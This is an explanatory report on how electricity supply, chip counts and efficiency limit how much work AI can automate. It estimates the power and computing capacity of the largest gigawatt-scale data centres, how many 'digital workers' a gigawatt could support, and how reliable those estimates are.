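# Computing power and energy as physical limits on AI automation

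## What does it take to turn electricity into automated work?

AI automation is the transfer of work, such as writing software or answering customers, from people to artificial intelligence systems. These systems run in data centres, which are buildings that house many computers and the equipment to power and cool them. Every task requires computation, which uses electricity. The amount of work that AI can take over in a given year therefore depends on how capable the software is and on two physical quantities, the number of specialised chips that factories have made and the amount of power that reaches them.

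One line of arithmetic describes this dependence. Its few units are easiest to learn by tracing the electricity's path.

### From the power plant to the chip

Electricity leaves a power plant at high voltage because delivering the same power at a higher voltage takes less current, which wastes less energy as heat in the wires. A substation next to the data centre, a yard of transformers and switches, lowers the voltage to a level the site can distribute. Some sites also burn gas in their own turbines, or start that way and join the grid later. *What you need to know about AI data centers*, by the research institute Epoch AI, describes such a plan for the campus in Abilene, Texas, that serves OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Diesel generators usually stand by for outages.

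The voltage keeps falling inside the site. *From Grid to Chip* (Song, Kong and colleagues, 2026) traces it from the medium-voltage supply at the site boundary to about 480 volts in the building, 48 volts in the rack (the cabinet that holds the servers), 12 volts on the circuit board and roughly 1 volt at the processor. Delivering the same power at a lower voltage takes more current. A rack that draws one megawatt at 48 volts carries about 20,000 amperes, and conductors for that much current are very hard to fit into a cabinet. At 800 volts, the level designers are now moving towards, the same rack would carry 1,250 amperes.

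A standard rack from Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, holds 72 chips and draws more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data centre, according to Epoch AI. Megawatt racks are expected but not yet in use. Nearly all the power a rack draws becomes heat. Liquid coolant flows through metal plates on the chips and carries the heat to a water loop, and chillers or cooling towers outside the building release it. Cooling also uses electricity, so a data centre's size in megawatts depends on whether one counts only the computers or the whole site.

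### Power, energy and computation

Power is the rate at which energy is produced or used. A watt is one joule per second, and a gigawatt (GW) is a billion watts. Cook estimates in *How much is a gigawatt?* that one gigawatt is about the output of an average French nuclear reactor, or the consumption of 800,000 American homes. Over the 8,760 hours of a year, a constant gigawatt adds up to 8.76 terawatt-hours (TWh). Seattle uses about 9 TWh a year, so its average draw is about 1 GW. Power plants and grid connections are rated in units of power, while the yearly consumption of a city or country is measured in units of energy.

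IT power is the electrical capacity that serves the computing hardware. Facility power is the capacity of the whole site, including cooling and conversion losses. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is facility power divided by IT power, so a site with no overhead would have a PUE of 1.0. Epoch AI's *Methodology* assumes 1.2 for the large cloud companies and 1.4 for everyone else, so 100 megawatts (MW) of IT power would need 120 or 140 MW of facility power. Companies often quote a lower PUE because the usual definition compares energy over a whole year, whereas a site must have enough capacity for the hottest afternoon. Google's yearly average in 2025 was 1.09.

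Not all IT power reaches the AI chips. In a breakdown based mainly on Nvidia's reference designs, Epoch AI multiplies overheads of 1.53 for the other parts of the server, 1.14 for network switches and management machines, and 1.4 for the building, which gives a total of 2.44. For every 100 watts the chips use, the rest of the server uses another 53, the remaining IT equipment about 21, and cooling, lighting and losses about 70. The chips therefore receive about 41% of the site's power.

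The unit of that computation is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on numbers with a decimal part. Chips differ widely in speed, so analysts express their computing power in H100-equivalents (H100e), named after Nvidia's H100 chip. One H100e is a peak of 1.979 × 10¹⁵ (about two million billion) FLOP per second in the low-precision 8-bit format common in training. The conversion suits training better than everyday use, where chips may run in other formats and memory often matters as much as arithmetic.

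Training produces a model from data, and inference runs the finished model to do work. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, estimates that a recent frontier training run took around 10²⁶ FLOP and that a single chatbot reply takes around 10¹⁴, so the training run used as much computation as about a trillion replies. At peak speed, one H100e would take a twentieth of a second to produce a reply and 1,600 years to complete the training run, while 100,000 of them would complete it in six days. In practice, chips run well below peak speed, so training takes longer.

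### From computation to finished tasks

A language model generates text one token at a time, each a piece of text about the length of a short word. For a chatbot, the finished reply may be the whole task, but an agent carries out a job in many steps. Mytton points out in *AI data center energy in 2026* that software can break one problem into many model calls, tool calls, retrieval steps and rounds of checking. All of these steps, and any failed attempts, count toward the computing power and energy the task uses.

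The quantities fit together like this:

*tasks per hour = IT power × share of capacity in use × computation per joule ÷ computation per task*

IT power times the share in use gives the electricity the computers consume. Multiplying that by computation per joule gives the FLOP performed, and dividing by the FLOP one task needs gives the number of tasks. *Where Do the Joules Go?* (Chung, Wu and colleagues, 2026) contains the core of this identity. Dividing throughput (work per unit of time) by power (energy per unit of time) cancels time and leaves work per unit of energy.

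A hypothetical site has 100 MW of IT power and uses half of it on average. Its hardware performs a trillion FLOP per joule, and each task takes 10¹⁸ FLOP, the same as 10,000 chatbot replies. In an hour, the computers consume 1.8 × 10¹¹ joules, perform 1.8 × 10²³ FLOP and finish 180,000 tasks.

| Change to the invented site | Tasks per hour |
|---|---|
| None | 180,000 |
| IT power doubles to 200 MW | 360,000 |
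| Share in use doubles to 100% | 360,000 |
| Computation per joule doubles | 360,000 |
| Computation per task doubles | 90,000 |
| All four double | 720,000 |

The first three doublings are worth the same in theory, but they differ greatly in what they require. Doubling IT power means building a second site's worth of equipment. Doubling the share in use may be impossible. Epoch AI puts average consumption at typically 60–80% of capacity, because of idle time and maintenance, so even perfect operation would add only a quarter to two-thirds. Owners have a strong incentive to use the rest. CSIS's *The AI Power Surge* compares data centres to refineries, which run day and night to earn back their capital.

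Computation per joule depends on both the chip and how the operator runs it. Chung and colleagues measured 46 models on two generations of Nvidia hardware, the H100 and the newer B200. At matched response speeds, language models on the B200 used a median 35% less energy, so each joule did about 50% more work. Individual results ranged from 82% less energy to 53% more. Batching, the practice of serving many requests at once, made a larger difference. A chip draws some power even when it is doing little, and larger batches spread that fixed draw over more tokens, cutting the energy per token by a factor of three to five. However, larger batches also slow the response to each user.

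Computation per task varies most of all. In the same measurements, an ordinary chat response took 184 joules on average, while a response to a hard science question, with the model reasoning at length, took 4,625, about 25 times as much. The difference comes from both the number of tokens and the energy per token. Qwen 3 32B, which can work in both modes, produced 11 times as many tokens when reasoning and used 2.1 times the energy for each, or about 23 times the energy in total. Each token took more energy because long chains of reasoning fill the chip's memory and leave room for fewer simultaneous requests. A heavier task can therefore also lower the computation that the hardware gets out of each joule, so the terms of the identity are not independent.

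Energy figures per task also need care because they cover different things. Chung and colleagues' 184 joules, or 0.05 watt-hours, covers only the chips, at their most efficient settings. Ostrovsky's figure of 0.6 watt-hours for a free chatbot's answer to a 100-word message includes a share of the energy used to develop the model. For agents, Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026) cites International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates of 1.1 watt-hours for a standard request and about 50 for one with reasoning, again for the chips alone.

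The same AI task now needs less electricity, but the typical task is getting bigger. The IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* describes power consumption per AI task falling at a rate unprecedented in the history of energy, while heavier uses such as agents spread.

The identity includes only power used for inference and only tasks that the AI can do. Training and experiments use electricity without completing any customer's task, though they may reduce the computation that later tasks need. If a system fails at a job no matter how much computation it uses, a larger power supply will not enable it to do that job.

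### Three meanings of "limit"

People who call electricity or chips a limit on AI may mean any of three things, and their disagreements are often about which one is meant.

Some limits are ceilings that no amount of time or money can overcome. PUE cannot fall below 1.0, and the share of capacity in use cannot rise above 100%. In March 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, claimed that whole sites have a ceiling too: "A one gigawatt factory will never become two" (NVIDIA, *Transcript*, 2026). This is right for a site with a fixed connection but too strong over several years, since sites do add turbines and grid capacity. Huang was also arguing that his own company's chips were the best use of scarce watts.

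Most of what people call limits on AI power restrict how much capacity can be added each year, rather than how much can ever be built. Song and colleagues estimate that building a data centre takes 18 to 36 months and that grid work takes 5 to 10 years. Whether these delays cause a shortage depends on how fast demand grows. Suppose a region has 10 GW of data centres, all in use, and can add 5 GW a year. If demand also grows by 5 GW a year, supply keeps up. If demand doubles every year, it reaches 80 GW after three years while supply reaches only 25 GW, a severe shortage even though the region can keep adding capacity.

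Even when capacity is available, it may be too expensive to be worth buying. Epoch AI estimates the capital cost of a gigawatt of IT power at $38 billion, with $26 billion for servers and networks and $12 billion for the building, land and utility works. At an assumed $50 per megawatt-hour, drawing a gigawatt all year costs about $440 million, far less than the $5.2 billion annual cost of the servers and networks if they are written off over an assumed five years. Ostrovsky concludes that operators who are prepared to pay for the chips can probably pay for the power. That seems right about cost, but it doesn't address how soon the power will be available. If price does limit automation, the cause is more likely to be the cost of hardware or how much customers will pay for the finished work.

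For this reason Lockwood (2026), in *GTC 2026 recap*, objects to "revenue per gigawatt", the measure Huang urged on his customers, which leaves out the money spent before the first token is produced. Which chip to buy depends on whether money or power is the tighter limit. A chip that doubles the tokens from each watt is a poor purchase if it costs three times as much and power is easy to get, but it may be a good one if the site's power connection is full.

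### Why the gigawatt became the yardstick

People used to measure data centres by floor area. Intel Capital's *Feeding the Leviathan*, an investor's account, describes the change to megawatts as racks grew denser, and the largest projects are now measured in gigawatts. The gigawatt is appealing partly because people can compare it to the output of a reactor or the demand of a city. A site's power capacity also lasts longer than its chips, which may change every few years while the substation and cooling plant stay. That capacity is therefore often settled long before anyone outside knows what will run there.

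A data center's power capacity is also hard to hide. Companies rarely publish how many chips they have installed, but cooling units and generators are visible from above, and permits list their capacities. Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers in an aerial photograph of a Google building in Omaha and estimated 210.5 MW of cooling capacity from the size of the fans. The water flow in a permit implied almost exactly the same figure. Most cases are less clear-cut, and Epoch judges that its estimates of IT power fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time.

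The gigawatt is an incomplete measure of automated work because it supplies only the first term of the identity. One site can do several times as much computation as another with equal power if its chips are a few generations newer. Announcements also do not always make clear whether a figure in gigawatts covers the whole facility or only its computers. A site with 1 GW of facility power and a PUE of 1.4 has only 0.71 GW for its computers.

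## How do gigawatt clusters compare with today's data centres?

Public evidence suggests that two data centres, both in the United States, had more than a gigawatt of IT power at the end of November 2026. Only one did at the start of that month. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranked Amazon's campus at New Carlisle, Indiana, first with about 1,037 MW. Amazon owns the chips there, and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, uses them. Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, owned by Elon Musk's AI company SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), was second with about 946 MW. OpenAI's Abilene campus was third with about 824 MW. For scale, the city of San Diego draws about 800 MW on average.

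By the end of November that order had changed, and Epoch AI's database ranked Colossus 2 first. The last column of the table below shows each site's computing capacity divided by its power.

| Site | Chip owner | IT power (MW) | Computing capacity (H100e) | H100e per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | 1,246 | 1,475,000 | 1,180 |
| New Carlisle | Amazon | 1,037 | 818,000 | 790 |
| Stargate Abilene | Oracle | 824 | 1,019,000 | 1,240 |
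| Prometheus | Meta | 676 | 770,000 | 1,140 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 | 1,210 |

Abilene has a quarter more computing capacity than New Carlisle but a fifth less power. New Carlisle uses Amazon's own Trainium2 chips, which do less arithmetic per watt than Nvidia's recent chips.

Sites now under construction would nearly double the power record. Epoch AI projects that Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin will reach about 2,263 MW in the second quarter of 2028. New Carlisle (1,925 MW), OpenAI's Stargate site in New Mexico (1,750 MW) and Meta's Hyperion (1,632 MW) would follow in the same year, and Colossus 2 would grow to 1,531 MW in 2027. Epoch AI (2025) expects the largest of these campuses to cover an area a fifth the size of Manhattan.

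DataCenterNews' *AWS's $11bn Indiana data centre powers Anthropic's AI growth* (2025) gives New Carlisle's eventual draw as 2.2 GW, 14% above Epoch's 1,925 MW of IT power. Cooling and losses would add about that much, so the two numbers probably describe the same plan.

### Measuring a data centre from above

When Epoch knows the number and type of chips at a site, it calculates IT power by multiplying the chip count by the server power per chip. This is more reliable than inferring IT power from the cooling equipment, but chip counts are harder to get.

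In September 2025 Colossus 2 had 121 air-cooled chillers, enough to cool about 200 MW, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026). SpaceX later filed an S-1, the document an American company submits before it sells shares to the public. The filing lists a first cluster of about 110,000 processors with 210 MW of "compute power", a second of 110,000 with 220 MW, and an expansion of at least 220,000 with more than 400 MW. Epoch interprets "compute power" as the power of the servers alone, which totals about 830 MW. Adding 14% for switches and management machines gives 946 MW. The cooling equipment visible in June 2026 would support about 850 MW of IT power, and the site's gas turbines about 900 MW. These three estimates, each based on different evidence, agree to within about 11%.

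New Carlisle is a harder case because Amazon cools its buildings with outside air, so there are no cooling towers to count. Epoch instead assumes by default that a building starts operating 150 days after its roof is complete, or later if the generators or cooling look unfinished. Its estimate for the first stage is well supported. In October 2025 the head of Amazon's cloud business said that about 500,000 Trainium2 chips were running in Indiana, which fits the seven buildings Epoch had already counted.

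The evidence that New Carlisle has reached a gigawatt is weaker. It passed that mark only when Epoch AI counted buildings 17 and 18 as operational on 19 October 2026. The latest high-resolution image in Epoch's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* (2026), taken on 3 June, shows equipment around both buildings still under construction. Epoch did not see the buildings running, so the October date is a sensible guess based on the roof rule plus four months for the unfinished work.

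The error margins are wide compared with the gaps in the ranking. Epoch AI's usual margin, a factor of 1.4 in either direction, gives a range of 740 to 1,450 MW for New Carlisle and 680 to 1,320 MW for Colossus 2, which is estimated at 946 MW. The cooling model alone can be off by a factor of two in either direction, depending on how fast the fans run, although Epoch AI found it nearly exact in the two cases where it knew the true capacity. The estimates can also change abruptly. Meta's Prometheus, fourth in the table above, was not in the top five in a version of Epoch AI's database from a few days earlier, and the figure for Colossus 2 rose by 300 MW between the two versions. These changes probably reflect new evidence, because a few days is too short to install that much hardware.

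Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* notes that SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, ranks New Carlisle fourth, while Epoch expected it to reach a gigawatt first. The size of the leading sites, around a gigawatt each, is much better established than their ranking.

### The world's existing data centres

The IEA's *World Energy Outlook 2026*, published in November, estimates the worldwide capacity of all data centres at 120 GW. The IEA expects another 120 GW by 2030, three-quarters of it for AI, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*. China, the United States and the European Union have 80% of current capacity, according to TRT Haber's *Uluslararası Enerji Ajansı uyardı*, a Turkish news report on the outlook.

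Within that total, the IEA tracks 93 "AI factories", large data centres designed for AI. Their capacity grew from under 2 GW to 17 GW in the two years to September 2026 and would reach about 50 GW if every site were finished. The 17 GW is what the IEA calls "inferred potential capacity", quoted in Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026), which means what the sites could support whether or not the racks are full. Epoch's separate count of 99 sites comes to 15.7 GW of IT power and 20.4 GW of facility power, so the two satellite surveys roughly agree.

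The tenfold growth may partly reflect which sites were counted. A list of sites that are new or expanding today will show very little capacity two years ago, because many of them did not exist then. Earlier in 2026 the IEA reported that AI factories had "more than tripled in capacity in the past 18 months". Tripling in 18 months means doubling about every 11 months, while a tenfold rise in 24 months means doubling about every 7. Growth may have sped up between the two counts, or the difference could come from a change in the list of sites.

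Most of the world's AI computing is outside the largest sites. Epoch AI estimates that chip sales through 2025 totalled about 20.2 million H100e. Colossus 2, with nearly 1.5 million, would be about 7% of that, and a smaller share of today's total because sales have continued.

Capacity is only the upper limit on what data centres draw. The IEA puts their consumption in 2025 at 485 TWh, so the average draw was

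*485 TWh ÷ 8.76 TWh per GW ≈ 55 GW,*

or about 46% of 120 GW. The comparison slightly understates how heavily the equipment runs, because the consumption is for 2025 and the capacity for late 2026. If consumption grew another 17% in 2026, as it did in 2025, the average draw would be about 65 GW, or 54% of capacity. Either way, around half of the capacity goes unused on average. The IEA explains that operators fill data centres with servers gradually and often ask for a larger grid connection than they need at first. It does not expect much change by 2030, when 1,000 TWh from 240 GW would be an average of 48%.

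A single gigawatt site is large by today's standards. Running at full power for a year, it would use 1.8% of the electricity that all the world's data centres consumed in 2025, though it would equal only 0.8% of their capacity. At 60–80% of full power, which Epoch considers typical of AI sites, it would use 5.3–7.0 TWh a year, or 1.1–1.4% of the 2025 total. It would still be a tiny part of the whole power system. The IEA expects data centres to use about 3% of the world's electricity in 2030, and a one-gigawatt site would account for less than a hundredth of that.

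AI sites also differ from ordinary data centres in how they use electricity. The power density of AI servers rose elevenfold between 2020 and 2025, and the IEA expects another fourfold increase by 2027, when one rack the size of a large refrigerator could have the peak demand of 65 households. The load is also less steady, because thousands of chips in a training run calculate together and then pause to exchange results. The IEA reports repeated swings of more than half the rated server load within a second. Conventional data centres do not have swings like this because they run many unrelated jobs.

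### Why the computing record grows faster than the power record

In August 2024 the largest AI site that Epoch knows of was a Google data centre in Papillion, Nebraska, with computing power equal to about 80,000 H100 chips (80,000 H100e). SpaceXAI's first Colossus overtook it within weeks and reached 200,000 H100e by February 2025. New Carlisle, Fairwater Atlanta and Prometheus then held the lead at different times, until Colossus 2 became the largest in the summer of 2026 with 1.1 million H100e. The trend through these record holders is a doubling of computing power every seven months.

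The power record doubles more slowly, every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The difference between the two rates implies a rise in the computation that each watt buys. Over twelve months the growth factors are:

*computing capacity: 2^(12/7) ≈ 3.3*

*power: 2^(12/10) ≈ 2.3*

*computing capacity per watt: 3.3 ÷ 2.3 ≈ 1.4*

Computation per watt grows by a factor of 1.4 a year, doubling about every 23 months. On a logarithmic scale, more electricity accounts for about 70% of the growth in the computing record and better chips for the remaining 30%.

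Capacity per megawatt rises in steps, when an owner installs a new generation of chips. Between October 2025 and June 2026, Colossus 2 almost quadrupled its power, from 239 to 946 MW, but its capacity per megawatt hardly changed because it was adding similar chips. New Carlisle's first sixteen buildings, which use Trainium2, provide about 750 H100e per megawatt. Its remaining buildings would provide about 1,050, assuming, as Epoch does, that they will hold the newer Trainium3.

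The estimated gain in computing per watt of 1.4 times a year is uncertain. The computing trend is based on ten past records. When Epoch randomly shifted the sizes and dates to imitate its own errors, the fitted growth mostly fell between 2.3 and 5.1 times a year. Dividing those figures by the power growth of 2.3 gives anything from no gain per watt to more than a doubling. For most sites, Epoch also derives computing capacity from power, using the efficiency of the chips each company usually buys, so the gain per watt partly reflects Epoch's assumptions about chips. Older data give some support for a gain. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI supercomputers*, which covers 2019 to 2025, found that performance grew 2.5 times a year while power doubled, which implies a gain of 1.25 times a year.

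The computing capacity of the largest data centre has so far kept to its trend. Extending the fitted line to the end of November 2026 gives about 1.4 million H100e, almost exactly the estimate for Colossus 2. Growth may then pause, as Epoch expected in June 2026 that no site would have meaningfully more capacity than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. It expected Google's Goodnight campus to reach 2.0 million H100e in October 2027, followed by a site in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, at 3.5 million in November and Hyperion at 3.7 million in January 2028. Epoch calls this a return to trend, although the trend's central estimate for January 2028 is about 5 million.

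Planned power falls further behind the trend. If the record of 1,246 MW doubled every ten months, it would pass 4 GW in the second quarter of 2028, but Fairwater Wisconsin, the largest site in Epoch's database, should have 2.3 GW by then. I hesitate to call this a slowdown, because Epoch lists a site only once construction has started, and the fastest builders need little more than a year to finish one.

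### Construction times and forecast dates

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (November 2025) reported that the sites it followed take 1 to 3.6 years to go from the first visible land clearing to a gigawatt of facility power, a range based partly on forecasts. New Carlisle took about 25 months, from February 2024 to March 2026. Colossus 2 took 13 to 16 months, helped by an existing building on the site.

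Construction times depend a good deal on the start and end points chosen. DataCenterNews dates the start of construction at New Carlisle to September 2024, seven months after Epoch's images show land clearing. It also describes the campus as fully operational in October 2025, when seven of the 30 planned buildings were running. Some companies call a site operational when it first draws power, others when the first computers are online.

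The same November 2025 publication forecast when five sites would reach a gigawatt of facility power, so we can check how such dates hold up. The right-hand column takes Epoch's later estimates and applies the ratio it used at the time, 1.3 watts of facility power per watt of IT power.

| Site | Forecast for 1 GW | Later estimates of facility power |
|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | January 2026 | 810 MW in December 2025, 1,180 MW in March 2026 |
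| Colossus 2 | February 2026 | 640 MW in April 2026, 1,230 MW in June |
| Fairwater Atlanta (then listed as Fayetteville) | March 2026, borderline | 830 MW in late November |
| Prometheus | May 2026 | 880 MW in late November |
| Stargate Abilene | July 2026 | 1,070 MW in early November |

New Carlisle was about two months late and Colossus 2 up to four. Abilene had half its present computing capacity in late May, and in June Epoch expected the other half at the beginning of November. Prometheus and Fairwater Atlanta had not reached a gigawatt by late November, and would fall short even at a ratio of 1.4. Epoch allows for an error of about three months in the dates of record-holding sites, so one or two of these delays could be chance, but the fact that all five sites were late suggests the forecasts were too optimistic.

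The forecast was more accurate about size. In it, Colossus 2 was the most powerful site of 2026, with 1.4 million H100e, close to Epoch's current estimate of 1.475 million.

Dates further ahead have also slipped. The projected completion of Fairwater Wisconsin has moved from September 2027 to the second quarter of 2028. Earlier buildings at New Carlisle needed 22 months after their foundations appeared, so Epoch counts 22 months from May 2026 and projects March 2028 for the last fourteen. But Epoch describes the land in an image from 3 June 2026 as still bare, with no foundations visible. The plans for 2027 and 2028 are real construction projects, but given this record, each will probably finish several months later than projected.

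### Huawei's site at Horinger

Almost all the sites so far are American. Epoch AI's most detailed study of a Chinese site covers a campus in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, where the electronics company Huawei runs its own Ascend chips. *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates the campus's IT power at 170 MW and its computing capacity at 81,000 H100e. Ben Cottier's accompanying report puts that capacity at 7% of Colossus 2's in the summer of 2026.

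That 7% is the product of two differences. Horinger has 18% of Colossus 2's power capacity, and it gets 41% as much computing from each megawatt (about 480 H100e, compared with 1,180). The smaller power capacity therefore explains more of the gap than the less efficient chips do. Limited access to chips may explain both, though, since an operator has little reason to build power and cooling for processors it cannot get.

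Epoch used satellite images to work out which buildings were running. Satellite cameras record different colours a fraction of a second apart, so a spinning fan leaves coloured smears in the image. Epoch found these smears on the cooling towers of three buildings, and water vapour above the towers of one. This evidence suggests that the first building started running in June 2025, 20 months after land clearing began, and that two more followed in May and August 2026. Colossus 2 added more than five times Horinger's total power in half the time.

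Epoch projects that Horinger will have 351 MW and 141,000 H100e in early 2028. Computing capacity would fall to about 400 H100e per megawatt, even though the newest building is due to use a later generation of Ascend chips. These numbers depend on local reports, including a rack occupancy rate of about 76% for the area, which Epoch applies to each building. An unconfirmed second phase could bring the campus to as many as 50 buildings.

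Horinger alone does not represent China's computing capacity, and it is probably not the country's largest campus. Epoch's June data list a site at Zhangbei, belonging to the internet company Alibaba, with about 130,000 H100e in January 2026. The database also concentrates on the United States, so it may have missed others. Larger Chinese projects are planned. The AI developer DeepSeek reportedly plans a site of about one gigawatt at Ulanqab, also in Inner Mongolia, with Huawei chips and partial operation in late 2027 or early 2028. The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre* attributes this to Bloomberg and notes that DeepSeek has not confirmed it. If the gigawatt refers to IT power and the chips provide no more computing power per watt than Horinger's do today, the finished site would have about 480,000 H100e, a third of what Colossus 2 had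 in November 2026.

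## How much work could a gigawatt of computing do?

A gigawatt of computing used only to run trained models could probably do the work of a few million people at any one moment, on tasks that AI can already do. The true number could easily be ten times higher or lower. Researchers usually express such estimates in digital workers, each equal to the output of one person on those tasks. A million digital workers could not necessarily take over a million jobs, because jobs can also include tasks that AI cannot yet do.

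### Counting workers in tokens

Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025) made the best-known estimate for a single company in *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*. They worked out how many tokens OpenAI's GPT-5 generated in a day and divided that by the number of tokens equivalent to one person's day of work.

They estimated the daily tokens twice. The first calculation started from the hardware. Press reports suggested that OpenAI had about 1.1 million H100e in 2025 and used 44% of it for inference, which is about 480,000 H100e. At peak speed those chips would perform 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP a day, and the authors assumed that they reach 5–30% of it. That left around 10²⁵ FLOP a day. A language model performs about two FLOP per token for each parameter it uses, a parameter being one of the numbers that training adjusts. OpenAI has not published GPT-5's size, so the authors guessed 50 to 300 billion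 parameters in use at a time, or 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token. The division is then

*10²⁵ FLOP per day ÷ (1 to 6 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token) ≈ 17 to 100 trillion tokens per day.*

The second calculation started from usage. ChatGPT probably sent about 4 billion messages a day, which at 4,000 tokens each makes 16 trillion tokens a day. Adding a quarter for companies that use the model through their own software gives 20 trillion. Combining the two calculations gave a median of 19 trillion. Google's models reportedly processed 980 trillion tokens in July 2025, or about 32 trillion a day, so the size of the estimate is at least plausible.

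Converting tokens to workers is harder, and Epoch AI, which published the estimate, again tried two methods. The first assumes that people think at about 380 words a minute, or roughly 240,000 tokens in eight hours. If one GPT-5 token equals one token of human thought, 19 trillion tokens equal the work of 80 million people. The second uses tests by METR, a research organisation that gives AI systems software tasks and compares the results with the time people need for the same tasks. GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to 1 million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour. At that rate, an eight-hour day of human work would take 0.8 to 8 million tokens, and 19 trillion tokens would equal the work of 2.4 to 24 million people.

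The combined median is 7 million digital workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. The METR comparison deserves more weight than thinking speed because it measures finished work, though only in software. Estimates for other tasks could be very different. For example, GPT-5 translates a text with far fewer tokens than you would expect from a person's thinking time.

In the summary line of the same publication, Denain and colleagues give the number as "tens of millions", several times their median of 7 million. That line may come from an earlier version of the calculation, because the text contains a similar mismatch. An older method, which divides computing capacity by the estimated computing power of a human brain (10¹⁵ FLOP per second), gives OpenAI only about 100,000 workers. Denain and colleagues call this around 500 times smaller than their own result. That would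 be true if their result were 50 million, but 7 million is only 70 times as many. The summary line could also refer to the mean, since a small chance of hundreds of millions pulls the mean far above the median. For a roughly lognormal distribution (symmetrical on a logarithmic scale) with this median and interval, the mean is about 50 million. The median is the better single number to quote, but the interval matters more than either.

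### Watts per worker

OpenAI had 1.9 GW of data-centre capacity at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI converts to about 1.7 million H100 equivalents (H100e). That is about 0.9 million H100e per gigawatt. The largest sites in late 2026 have between 0.8 and 1.2 million per gigawatt of IT power, so the ratio is still reasonable.

The next step needs the amount of computing that matches an hour of skilled work. A blogger, caseymilkweed, in *Compute as People*, puts it at half an H100-hour, meaning one H100 running for thirty minutes. The derivation goes through prices. In METR's tests, about $80 of model use at OpenAI's and other developers' list prices did the work of 13 hours of human labour, or roughly $6 per hour of work. Renting an H100 from Amazon's cloud cost about twice that per hour. With this assumption,

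*900,000 H100e ÷ 0.5 = 1.8 million workers per gigawatt*

*1 GW ÷ 1.8 million ≈ 560 watts per worker.*

That is a little under half the average draw of an American home. Digital workers run all 168 hours of the week, while a full-time employee works 40, so matching the weekly hours of 1.8 million digital workers would take 7.6 million employees.

The half-hour figure is unreliable because it infers computing use from prices. If an H100 rented for $3 an hour, the same $6 would buy two H100-hours, and a gigawatt would support only 450,000 workers. Another test cited by caseymilkweed, of AI agents doing machine-learning research, cost about $123 per eight-hour run. That is about $15 an hour, two and a half times the $6 used here. An agent also may not produce the same work in eight hours as an expert would.

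Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI gives a better figure because it starts from chips and tokens. Seven million people working eight hours a day do 56 million hours of work, while 480,000 H100e provide 11.5 million H100-hours a day. That is 0.21 H100-hours per hour of work, less than half of caseymilkweed's figure. The two estimates are not fully independent, since both rely partly on METR's tests.

The table below scales the calculation to the world's roughly one billion knowledge workers, a number from caseymilkweed. The first row divides the assumed half hour by ten, and the last row multiplies it by ten.

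| H100-hours per hour of work | Workers per GW | Watts per worker | A billion working nonstop | Same weekly hours as a billion employees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 18 million | 56 | 56 GW | 13 GW |
| 0.21 (from Epoch AI's median) | 4.3 million | 230 | 230 GW | 56 GW |
| 0.5 (caseymilkweed) | 1.8 million | 560 | 560 GW | 130 GW |
| 5 | 180,000 | 5,600 | 5,600 GW | 1,300 GW |

The last column is the fairer comparison with people. The first row requires 13 GW, less than the 17 GW that the IEA already counts in large AI data centres. The half-hour assumption requires 130 GW, slightly more than all the world's data centres have today. Supplying the power in the last row for a year would take about a third of the electricity that the world is likely to consume in 2030. The computing needed per hour of work is still so uncertain that existing sites might be enough, or the power system might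 have to be rebuilt.

Energy per task offers a rough check on the middle of this range. An AI worker drawing 560 watts uses 4.5 kilowatt-hours in eight hours, and the chips receive about 41% of that, or 1.8 kilowatt-hours. The IEA estimates that a standard request to an agent uses 1.1 watt-hours and one with reasoning uses 50. The chips' share would therefore cover about 1,700 standard requests, or 37 with reasoning at a rate of one every 13 minutes. That could well amount to a day's work in programming or analysis. A job that needed several hundred reasoning requests a day would belong near the bottom of the table.

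### Counting agents by memory

A year after the OpenAI estimate, Epoch AI addressed the question using the supply of hardware. It defined an agent as one continuously running session of a model like those behind the programming tools Claude Code and Codex. Each agent keeps the text of its session in memory beside the processor, so memory limits how many agents one processor can serve. The supply of memory also limits how many processors manufacturers can make. In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) used projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory chips inside an AI processor, from 2025 through 2027 to calculate how many processors equivalent to Nvidia's GB300 the industry could build. They then multiplied that number by the number of agents each processor can run at once.

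Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* estimates that a gigawatt of computing could run 33 to 171 million frontier-model agents at the same time. Running day and night, they would work as many hours a week as 140 to 700 million full-time employees. By comparison, the United States has about 100 million knowledge workers. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, a more efficient open model, the same hardware could run about 1.9 billion agents, equal in hours to 8 billion full-time workers.

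The gap between the two kinds of model is larger than most of the other uncertainties. By Li and Bye's figures, a frontier agent needs 11 to 58 times as much hardware as a DeepSeek agent. Their count also does not include delays in using the chips that slow data centre construction could cause.

Li and Bye count the agents that a stock of chips can run, and a test by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis can be used to convert that count to power. In *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026), the firm replayed recorded sessions of agents fixing software, with up to 200 steps each, and added simulated agents until the system could no longer answer fast enough. The slowest service level required most requests to run at 20 tokens per second or more and 95% of replies to begin within ten seconds. Forkast, a news site, reports that a rack of GB300s running DeepSeek V4 Pro supported 91,507 agents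 per megawatt, about 20 times as many as the older H200 chip.

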